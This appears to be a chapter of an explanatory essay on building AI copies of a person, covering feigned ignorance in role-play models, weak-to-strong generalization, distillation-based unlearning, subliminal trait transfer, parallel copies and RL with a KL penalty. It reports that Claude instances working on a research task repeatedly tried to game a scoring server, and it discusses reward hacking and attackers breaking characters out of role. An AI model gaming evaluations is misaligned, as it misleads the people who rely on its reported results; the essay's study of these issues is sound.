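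There is also a statistical reason why it is difficult to build a copy that is ignorant of the right things. In the study of fees, the twins' answers matched the people's about 52% of the time, because the twins were almost always right and the people were right 52% of the time. Suppose the engineers had made the twins choose wrong definitions at random until they, too, were right 52% of the time. Each twin would then match its person only about 35% of the time, assuming that both spread their errors evenly:

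$$0.52^2 + \frac{0.48^2}{3} \approx 0.35$$

The twins would have the right score, but they would be wrong about different fees than the people they copy. To match the individual answers too, a model would need to know which fees each person had come across, and the record doesn't contain that. So researchers who judge copies by how often individual answers match will tend to prefer a copy that knows more than the person.

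If Ana's errors are all systematic, a copy that makes as many errors, but at random, agrees with her on 52% of cases. A copy that doesn't imitate her errors and is right 95% of the time agrees with her on 67%. The engineers could do better than both only if they had data on her actual mistakes, in enough detail to show where they occur.

### Training a model to act ignorant

Some researchers have trained models to give less capable answers instead of only instructing them to. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a relatively small pretrained model, separately for each of nine historical and fictional characters, including Beethoven, Julius Caesar and Lord Voldemort. Most of the training text came from another language model rather than from the characters themselves. That model wrote between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes for each character, starting from sources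 such as Wikipedia pages.

The researchers noticed that a model playing an ancient Roman might write computer code on request, so they added fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character couldn't know and the character reacts with confusion. They then asked several versions of Beethoven how to write a quicksort, a standard sorting program, in Python. A version trained without the protective scenes answered, while the version trained with them apologized and said it didn't understand.

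Given only a prompt telling it to be Beethoven, ChatGPT wrote that it didn't know what Python was, but then compared arranging notes in a piece of music to arranging elements in a sorting algorithm. The real Beethoven couldn't have made that comparison. The model followed the instruction to deny knowing about Python but still used what it had learned about sorting.

Shao and colleagues report that the protective scenes also worked for new questions on topics that the characters shouldn't know about. But the evidence is limited, because GPT-3.5 graded the answers on a seven-point scale and the researchers otherwise relied on individual conversations. Making Beethoven ignorant of computers is also much easier than making Ana's copy ignorant of one disease, because a model can learn the simple rule that Beethoven doesn't know about anything invented after 1827, and no comparable rule covers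 what Ana forgot from medical school.

Ordinary human sloppiness is also hard to train into a model. *VicSim* (2025) simulates victims in conversation with an emergency dispatcher. Only 4.12% of the real people's utterances were free of grammar mistakes, compared with more than 88% of the language model's. The researchers then used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell the model's output from human text and the model learns to fool it. The model made more mistakes after this training, but more than 55% of its utterances still had none. That closes only about two-fifths of the gap, even though the training specifically rewarded the model for sounding human. (Many of the people's mistakes were probably due to haste or distress, not ignorance of grammar.)

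Park and colleagues had mixed results when they fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. The model matched people's survey answers 75.2% of the time, and its answers varied more naturally than those of the prompted copies. But in the economic games, it was no closer to human behaviour on the measure of hyper-rationality. It stopped favouring the most profitable choices, but it then contributed more generously than people do and gave the same answer for nearly everyone.

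### Whether the knowledge is gone

A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't remove any of the model's knowledge. GPT-4.1 can answer as a man who has never heard of a resort fee, then explain resort fees in the next conversation, when the prompt no longer mentions him. Even if a copy made by prompting alone imitates a person perfectly, the underlying model still contains everything it learned in pretraining, not just what that person knows.

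Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it could in principle erase knowledge. Shao and colleagues say that they train the model to forget, but they also describe the trained characters as "pretending to be unaware", which seems more accurate. Training on fewer than 100 scenes per character made the models refuse new questions as well as the ones in the scenes. We would expect this if each model had learned a general habit of acting confused about modern things, and it would be surprising if so few examples had erased each piece of modern knowledge separately. To apply that habit, the model also has to recognize that Python is modern, which probably requires it to retain some information about Python. The researchers didn't test whether a different prompt or further training would bring the answers back, so it remains an inference that the knowledge is still there.

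Shao and colleagues treat the surplus knowledge as a security risk, because an attacker who gets a character to step outside its role might gain access to everything the model can do. They also see a possible benefit in keeping it, since a simulated thinker from the past could draw on far more information than any human brain can hold. Peng and colleagues similarly suggest that digital twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as exact replicas. A hospital might reasonably prefer such an adviser if it wanted Ana's manner with patients but more knowledge of rare diseases than she has.

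## What happens when a less able person teaches a more able model

A prompt can at least tell a pretrained model to use only what Ana knows, but a list of her diagnoses contains no such instruction. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a pretrained model on several thousand of her answers and gives it no other guidance. Her answer is correct in 70% of cases, so most of the record can't show whether the model should learn to give her answer or the correct one. The model may learn to repeat her mistakes, or her answers may mainly direct it to medical knowledge it already has, in which case it could diagnose better than she does.

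Researchers call the second outcome weak-to-strong generalization. Many study it because they expect AI systems to become more able than the people who train them, and they want to know how much of its ability such a system could show after training on flawed human answers.

### Small models in the role of the person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small language model. They first fine-tuned this teacher on the correct answers to a task. The teacher then answered a fresh set of questions and got some of them wrong. Next, the researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's answers, without marking which were wrong. Finally, they fine-tuned the larger model separately on correct answers, to estimate the best score it could reach. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student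 recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{best score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If Ana scores 70%, a model trained on her answers scores 80%, and the same model trained on confirmed diagnoses scores 90%, the share is one half. A share of zero means the student is no better than its teacher.

The models were from the same family as OpenAI's GPT-4, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language and common sense, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of several replies people would prefer, which is a task used in training ChatGPT.

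| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Preferred ChatGPT replies | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every combination, but the size of the gain varied widely. In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap than smaller students with the same teacher. The chess teachers always gave their most probable move, so these students weren't just averaging out random variation in a teacher's moves, as a copy of Ana at a low temperature would.

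Burns and colleagues' most successful method for increasing the gains adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagrees. On the language questions, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. They also tried a chain of models, each teaching one slightly larger than itself. This helped in chess, but it helped little on the language questions and not at all on the ChatGPT task. The confidence method deliberately loosens the imitation, so someone who wanted a faithful copy of Ana would have no reason to use it. The results of plain fine-tuning are therefore the better guide to what her copy would do.

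In a related experiment, the teacher's limit was the difficulty of the examples, not mistakes in them. Researchers trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, then tested them on much harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. This suggests that training on a modest player's correct solutions doesn't necessarily bring out whatever ability a model has in difficult positions.

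### Which mistakes the student learns

A student that agreed with its teacher on every question would get the same score as the teacher and recover none of the gap. In many of Burns and colleagues' experiments with plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have learned some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students agreed with the mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

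Whether a student copies its teacher's mistakes depends largely on how easily it can predict them. Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions, each represented by a long list of numbers taken from inside a model. The teacher used only the first part of each list. The student used the whole list, so it could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly, and it scored barely higher than the teacher. The researchers then replaced the teacher's answers with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to keep the error rate the same. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves, because the errors followed no pattern it could learn.

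The third version combined random errors with errors that came from the teacher's own limits. A teacher that used 300 numbers per question supplied the answers, and the researchers flipped some of the answers at random. The student scored about as well as the teacher had before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the teacher's systematic ones, much as we would expect from a model trained to imitate a person who makes both kinds.

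So even a mistake that Ana makes every time something triggers it may not pass to the model. If the record leaves out the trigger, the mistake looks random, like her slips at the end of a night shift.

Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's answer to every question, as a remark such as "I think this is correct", so the student only had to repeat it. The average share recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 even with the confidence method. The students still had their knowledge from pretraining, but training on these answers no longer led them to use it.

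### The misfit result

A theorem makes the connection between disagreement and improvement exact. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider tasks where the answer is a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Let $D(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, $t$ the true values, $a$ the teacher's predictions and $s$ the student's. Under the conditions below,

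$$D(s,t) \le D(a,t) - D(s,a)$$

The last term is the misfit, the error left after the student fits the teacher as closely as it can. The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least this amount.

Suppose two patients have test results of 1 and 2 and will stay in hospital for 4 and 8 days. Ana predicts 7 and 9 days. From pretraining, the student has learned that the length of stay is proportional to the test result, but not how many days each unit adds. Training on Ana's predictions finds the number $k$ that brings the student's predictions, $k$ and $2k$, closest to hers. The sum $(k-7)^2 + (2k-9)^2$ is smallest at $k = 5$, so the student predicts 5 and 10 days.

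| | First patient | Second patient | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True stay | 4 | 8 | |
| Ana | 7 | 9 | (9 + 1) / 2 = 5 |
| Student trained on Ana's predictions | 5 | 10 | (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 |

The misfit is the average of $(5-7)^2$ and $(10-9)^2$, which is 2.5. The student improves on Ana by exactly this amount, even though it never sees a true value. But the theorem concerns only the average, so the student can still be further from the truth than Ana on a single patient, as it is on the second.

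Four conditions have to hold:

- The measure of error is squared error.
- The rules available to the student form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also available.
- The true rule is one of them.
- The student finds the rule that fits the teacher best over all cases, not only over a sample.

The proof treats each set of predictions as a point in space and uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student's point is the closest available one to the teacher's. The truth is also available, and so is every point on the straight line from the student to the truth, because the set of available points is convex. No point on that line can be closer to the teacher than the student is, so the angle at the student, between the teacher and the truth, must be at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared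 distances from the student to each of them, which is the inequality above.

A student that reproduces its teacher perfectly has a misfit of zero and is no more accurate than the teacher. If Ana had predicted 5 and 10 days, the student would have matched her predictions and repeated her error. If it had been free to choose any prediction for each patient separately, it would have reproduced her original 7 and 9. The student can improve on Ana because it can express the truth but can't express some of her mistakes.

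When the student cannot represent the truth, disagreeing with the teacher may make it less accurate than the teacher. Suppose the student is built on the wrong assumption that every patient stays equally long. It then predicts 8 days for both patients, the closest it can get to Ana's answers. Its predictions differ from hers, but their average squared error is 8, worse than her 5.

Charikar and colleagues tested the result on invented data, and on predicting molecules' physical properties and scores for essays and reviews. The gain generally followed the misfit closely. But in one of the molecular tests, students of all eight teachers had errors between 3% and 19% larger than the exact theorem allows, so its conditions held only approximately. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for realistic cases, where the best available rule is only near the truth and the student trains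 on a limited number of answers. One of the extra error terms shrinks with the fourth root of the number of answers, so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many.

Ana's diagnoses are categories, which the original theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to the usual training objective for categories, again for convex sets. Real networks generally don't meet that condition, and a version with a weaker condition adds another error term. These results are about the probabilities a model assigns, not directly about how often its top choice is right. Disagreeing with Ana can raise or lower that accuracy. Suppose Ana is right in 70% of cases and a copy disagrees with her in 20%. If the copy is right and she is wrong in 12% of all cases, she is right and it is wrong in 3%, and both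 are wrong in the other 5%, the copy scores 79%. If the 12% and the 3% are swapped, it scores 61%.

### Pretraining, and too much imitation

Newer studies support the idea that a weak teacher mainly brings out what a student already has. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points in pretraining. The ability to surpass a weak teacher emerged fairly abruptly during pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how the teacher's answers could draw out features that the student acquired earlier. The account assumes that the student has prior knowledge of the task, and it doesn't show that this happens in every real model.

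The same research suggests that a student can train on its teacher's answers for too long. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits those answers should learn to imitate its teacher perfectly. In the ChatGPT task, when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required knowing the correct answers.

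Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, similarly conclude from theory that too much optimization makes the student rely too heavily on its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student had far more capacity than the teacher. So a shortage of data, which hurts a copy trained from scratch, may help a pretrained copy outscore the person by giving it fewer chances to learn her mistakes.

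Even stopping training at the right time doesn't guarantee the right answers. Under the bound that Yao, Wang and colleagues derive, the student can improve at first and then plateau at a level set by the teacher's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, training on a weak teacher's answers doesn't in general lead to the true rule. The student can also end up worse than its teacher. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), this often happens with plain fine-tuning when the questions differ from those the teacher learned on. A hospital that asked Ana, a specialist in adults, to label children's cases might therefore get a model that diagnoses children worse than she does.

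Better training methods can recover much more of the gap, at least in some experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two researchers spend seven days on the problem with small open models: a teacher with about half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The student had to judge which of two chat replies was better, and the researchers recovered 23% of the gap. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6, working on their own for five more days, developed methods that recovered 97%. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method recovered 94% on a mathematics task but only 47% on a coding task, and that it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic applied it to its production model Claude Sonnet 4.

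The Claude instances could also submit their attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers, and they repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. So that search used information beyond the teacher's answers. A hospital with only Ana's diagnoses couldn't find out which of several hundred training methods gives the most accurate model.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports almost complete recovery when the student is trained only on the teacher's answers that are predicted to be correct. This method is harder to use with a human teacher because the predictor relies on the teacher's internal activity, which engineers can read directly from a model. To use it with Ana, they would need something like the brain recordings in Wyeth's proposal. Simpler methods are less reliable. Of those that EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried on open models, only a version of the confidence method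 showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

### Students that start from nothing

A model with no earlier knowledge has none for the person's answers to bring out, but it can sometimes still beat its teacher. Goldberg's regressions started with no information about psychiatric patients, and most of them outscored the clinicians they imitated. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a small neural network that starts from random parameters and trains only on a weaker model's answers, and it also claims a provable gain. A network's design can make some patterns easier to learn than others, and the teacher's mistakes may be among the harder ones. But the design can't supply a fact about a rare disease if that fact appears nowhere in the answers or the notes.

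Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of student directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on the English text alone. The second model, which never learned Korean, then served as the teacher for both the bilingual model and a new model with random initial parameters. They trained both students to match the teacher's probabilities on English and Korean text until their KL divergence from it was close to zero.

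Both students' outputs now almost perfectly matched those of a model that knew no Korean. The researchers then trained both students on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the student that had started from random parameters learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. Training the bilingual student to match the teacher's outputs had evidently hidden its Korean without removing it. An experiment in which the missing ability was multiplication and division had the same result.

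Engineers who want to remove an ability from a model don't usually have a second model that never had it. So Lee and colleagues also trained the full model to perform badly on Korean or on multiplication and division, then used this suppressed model as the teacher for a randomly initialized student. In further training, the suppressed model relearned the lost ability quickly. The student took substantially longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model trained from scratch on data without that material.

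In arithmetic, the benefit was smaller with one of the three suppression methods, though the student still resisted relearning better than its teacher. That teacher was a poor one, answering only 62% of addition and subtraction problems correctly and still solving 6.8% of the problems it was supposed to fail, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher produced by the best method.

There are also intermediate cases between a pretrained student and an empty one. Lee and colleagues mixed the suppressed model's parameters $\theta$ with random noise $N$, so that the student started from

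$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard and $\beta$ the strength of the noise. Then they trained the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. The larger $\alpha$ was, the harder it became to restore the lost ability, and the more training the student needed to regain its other skills. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference, while multiplication and division required at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation.

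Suppose Ana speaks no Korean. A fine-tuned copy could imitate her so well that it never produced a Korean sentence, yet a little more training might still bring the language back. A copy trained from scratch on her words would have to learn Korean from the beginning. But a real person like Ana, who gives one answer at a time, is a much less informative teacher than the ones in this study, which gave a probability for every possible continuation of a large amount of text. A copy trained from scratch might therefore lack many of the abilities Ana has, as well as those she doesn't.

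### When teacher and student share a starting point

A model has one known way to pass on traits that its answers don't visibly contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and his colleagues made a language model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the same original model, trained on those lists, also came to favor owls more. The effect generally disappeared when the model trained on the lists came from a different original model.

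A little algebra shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by approximately $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each parameter does. One small step of training the student to match those outputs, with squared error and a step size of $\eta$, changes its parameters by $\eta J^{\mathsf{T}}J\delta$. The product of this change with $\delta$ is

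$$\delta^{\mathsf{T}}\left(\eta J^{\mathsf{T}}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2,$$

which is never negative. So whatever the inputs are about, the step can't take the student away from the teacher's trait, and it usually takes it towards the trait. The argument needs both models to use nearly the same parameters for the same purposes. If the student starts somewhere else, a change that makes one model like owls may do something quite different in the other.

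Ana doesn't meet this condition because her brain shares no parameters with the network. The algebra therefore gives no reason to expect her diagnoses to pass on a hidden taste for owls or a skill that they don't display. A copy could still infer unstated things about her from patterns in what she writes. If engineers added cases written by another model to her record, that model and the copy could meet the condition, and the copy might then acquire the other model's traits.

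### From model teachers to a human one

The experiments with small teachers show that a student model can outscore the teacher that supplied all its training answers. They are a less reliable guide to how far an AI trained to imitate a person would outscore that person. Burns and colleagues warn that their teachers may have been unusually hard to imitate, because nobody pretrains a language model to predict the mistakes of smaller language models. But pretraining data is full of human mistakes, so a future model could be very good at predicting a person's errors. The experiment that made imitation trivial suggests how much of the gain might then disappear.

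They also worry that the correct answers, or something close to them, may have been in the pretraining text. That would make the results too optimistic for their purpose, supervising machines that know more than any human. It would make the results more realistic for a copy of Ana, but not for a copy of someone like Carlsen, who outplays nearly everyone in the training data.

One of their tests avoids the problem. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, to teach models that had learned from images without category labels. The best student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it trained on correct labels. So a teacher can bring out an ability greater than its own, even when the student's earlier training included no labeled answers.

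Another difference is that the students in these studies received only questions and answers, with no sign that the answers came from a particular person. A copy is usually instructed to answer as Ana, which makes her mistakes part of the task. If the model can also recognize when someone wants the correct diagnosis instead, it could learn her errors well under that instruction and still answer more accurately without it. An experiment that trains on unattributed answers can't show how well a model would separate answering as Ana from answering correctly.

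Burns and colleagues suggest making the test more human by having eight- or nine-year-old children supply the training answers for the strongest models. The children would make human mistakes, and researchers would know the correct answers. To test imitation of one person, researchers would have to train a separate model on each child's answers and count how many of that child's own mistakes it repeated.

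## Speed, numbers, selection and further training

An exact copy of Ana, which no engineer can build today, would be right in 70% of cases, as she is. The hospital could still get much more out of the copy than out of Ana. It could run hundreds of instances through the night, each working faster than Ana can think, keep only the best of many attempts, or train the copy further.

### Machine time in working years

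The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that does what a human mind does, but faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the main passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An emulation of a brain running at 10,000 times normal speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (Bostrom also imagines the faster mind watching a friend's teacup fall for several hours, which is generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or 75 minutes at 10,000 times the speed.)

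To convert machine time into human working time, let $N$ be the number of copies, $s$ their speed compared with the person's and $h$ the hours that each one runs. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, then

$$\text{working years} = \frac{N \times s \times h}{2000}$$

A copy that thinks no faster than Ana but runs all 8,760 hours of the year does 4.4 working years' worth of work, and 500 such copies do 2,190 years' worth.

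For language models, $s$ is hard to determine. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute. That comes to roughly 240,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. By this measure, a copy that produces 100 tokens a second thinks 12 times as fast as Ana and does about 53 years of her work in a year.

But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. If Ana's copy used as many tokens per task, running it for a year would be equivalent to between 1.6 and 16 working years instead of 53. Epoch AI combined both measures to estimate that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around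 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models could already do.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. If they ran all year, they would put in 219 million working years. The forecast is about models far more able than Ana, but a million copies of her at that speed would work the same number of hours.

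Extra speed can also make a copy more accurate on a single case. Suppose Ana is right 70% of the time after ten minutes' thought and 78% of the time after two hours'. A copy running at 12 times her speed could fit two hours of thought into a ten-minute appointment and be right 78% of the time. The proof about exact copies still holds, because it compares the person and the copy over the same number of steps. But speed doesn't help with everything. A blood culture takes the same time to grow however fast the doctor thinks, and a copy with fixed parameters may learn little from its additional years.

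Adding copies helps less reliably than increasing speed. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to one of Bostrom's chapters, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. The guide suggests that one possible advantage of groups is that their members know different things and approach problems differently, which isn't true of five hundred copies of Ana.

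In the discussion below the guide, a commenter claims that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames how science is organized. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, says that each experiment in that field had to be much more complicated than the last, and doubts that shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged. Neither explanation is a reason to expect a thousand times as many discoveries from a thousand times as many working years.

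### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose Ana has a 5% chance of solving a puzzling case in one attempt. If 100 copies try independently, they all fail with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds. The attempts have to differ, so the hospital shouldn't run the copies at a temperature near zero. The hospital also needs a way to identify the right answer, such as a laboratory test.

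An average success rate of 5% can also hide very different situations:

| Ana's chances | One attempt | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every problem | 5% | 99.4% |
| 10% on half the problems, zero on the rest | 5% | 50% |
| Certain success on one problem in 20, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the copies' errors are perfectly correlated. They all fail on the same problems, so the other 99 attempts are useless.

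Real models fall between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. On a set of real software faults, where automatic tests could check each repair, one model fixed 15.9% with a single attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault, 250 independent attempts would have fixed practically all of them. It must have had very little chance, or none, on many of the 44% it never fixed.

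A much smaller model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, the second figure would have been about 86%. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code. None of the models imitated one person, but the same arithmetic applies to a copy of Ana. Repeated attempts can make the copy succeed often where Ana rarely does, but they are very unlikely to produce a diagnosis that she would practically never think of.

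Recognizing a correct answer can be harder than producing one. Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. But when the researchers chose one answer per problem without knowing which was right, either by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

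A check that sometimes passes wrong answers sets a limit that more attempts can't remove. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right and $f$ the chance that a wrong attempt passes. Suppose right answers always pass and the hospital keeps trying until something does. The accepted answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 5%, 84% of accepted answers are right if the check passes 1% of wrong answers, but only 34% are right if it passes 10%. The number of attempts doesn't affect these percentages. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that on two programming benchmarks with incomplete tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the harm from accepting wrong programs soon outweighed the benefit of trying again. They conclude that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong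 one this way, however many attempts it makes.

The hospital could have copies of Ana check each other's diagnoses, and people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to think of one. But if Ana always mistakes one disease for another, the copies that check will probably approve the mistake.

A majority vote without any check works only if the errors differ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a formula for how the error rate depends on the correlation between attempts. If a single attempt has error rate $e$, the combined error rate of $m$ attempts is $e$ when their errors are perfectly correlated and $e^m$ when they are independent. However, $e^m$ is too low for a majority vote, because it is the chance that every attempt is wrong. If Ana errs 30% of the time at random, three independent copies of her are all wrong in 2.7% of cases, but at least two are wrong in 21.6%.

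Even models from different companies make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

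*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small exploratory test, where four models from two companies all failed the same six of 46 science questions. A hospital that polls 15 copies of one doctor should expect even less variety in the answers, so the vote would do little more than a low sampling temperature does.

### Dividing a question among copies

Copies can also work on different parts of a question. Suppose a patient takes 30 drugs, and Ana wants to know whether any two of them interact badly. Checking all 435 pairs at two minutes each would take her 14.5 hours, so in practice she checks only the few that worry her. A group of 435 copies could check every pair in two minutes. Ana could check any one pair herself, but she couldn't check them all in an ordinary appointment.

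Christiano's proposals go further, because the next model learns from the whole team. In *Against mimicry*, he suggests imitating a person who has an AI's help. The AI performs a robot's basic motions, and the new model learns to string them together. In a related plan called amplification, the helpers are copies of the person. Ana splits a hard question into five smaller ones, gives each to a copy and combines the answers. Engineers then train a new copy to give the team's answer directly. In the next round, five of these new copies help Ana, each trained to answer as the team of six did.

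After six rounds, one answer represents the work of 19,531 Anas, or about 2.4 working years of thought if each spends 15 minutes. The final model is still imitating, but the organization it imitates has never existed.

People disagree about whether such an organization has abilities that Ana lacks. Given enough time, people who follow simple rules with pen and paper can carry out any computer program. A large enough team of clerks could therefore work through a chess program's calculations and beat a grandmaster, even if none of them played well. A sceptic can reply that the skill came from whoever wrote the program, and that a team of mediocre players wouldn't know which rules to follow.

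According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom distinguishes fast minds and large groups from "quality superintelligence", which can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice. He thinks each form could eventually lead to the others, for example if a large group designed a cleverer machine. But Byrnes's objection to learning from notes applies here too. If a problem depends on concepts that take months to acquire and that no copy has, dividing it among copies with fixed parameters may not help any of them understand it. Amplification seems to add a great deal on problems that split neatly, like the drug interactions. For other problems, the case for amplification rests mostly on what could happen in principle.

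Mistakes also accumulate. If a question has ten parts and the copies answer each correctly 95% of the time, they get all ten right only 60% of the time. Giving each part to three copies and taking the majority answer raises this to 93%, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of the 19,531 Anas in the larger tree has a one-in-10,000 chance of making a mistake that spoils the final answer. If nobody catches these mistakes, the answer is wrong about 86% of the time.

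### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Training can also continue after the model has learned to imitate. The best-known early example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network chose the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had it play against earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

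AlphaGo combined these networks with a search through possible continuations, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Imitation gave it a sensible starting point, but later training rewarded any winning move, including moves no human in the data would have played.

DeepMind soon replaced this approach with one that used no human games. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, began with random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games for comparison was better at predicting human moves but worse at Go. DeepMind later applied the same approach to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

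Developers still normally pretrain a language model to imitate human text before they apply reinforcement learning. A program can learn Go from random play because each game has a clear winner, but random letters almost never form a useful answer that training could reward.

### The KL penalty

A reward rarely measures exactly what its designers want, and a model may find strange ways to earn it. Developers often try to prevent this by penalizing the model for moving away from its imitative starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ the new one and $R$ the reward, training maximizes

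$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For complete answers $x$, the best policy is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

An answer the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero, and an unlikely one needs a high reward to become common. With $\beta$ at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000.

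Making an event certain requires a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$ from the starting policy, where $p$ is the event's original probability. Suppose the starting policy is an exact copy of Ana, who has a one-in-a-million chance per shift of ordering a fatal dose. Making the dose certain would require 13.8 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Ordering it on half of all shifts would require only 6.2. So even with an exact copy, the KL penalty has to be fairly strong to prevent fatal doses if a faulty reward happens to favour them.

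In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) argue that the problem is much worse when the starting policy is only a learned approximation of the person. They describe the penalty as standard for the leading language models of 2024.

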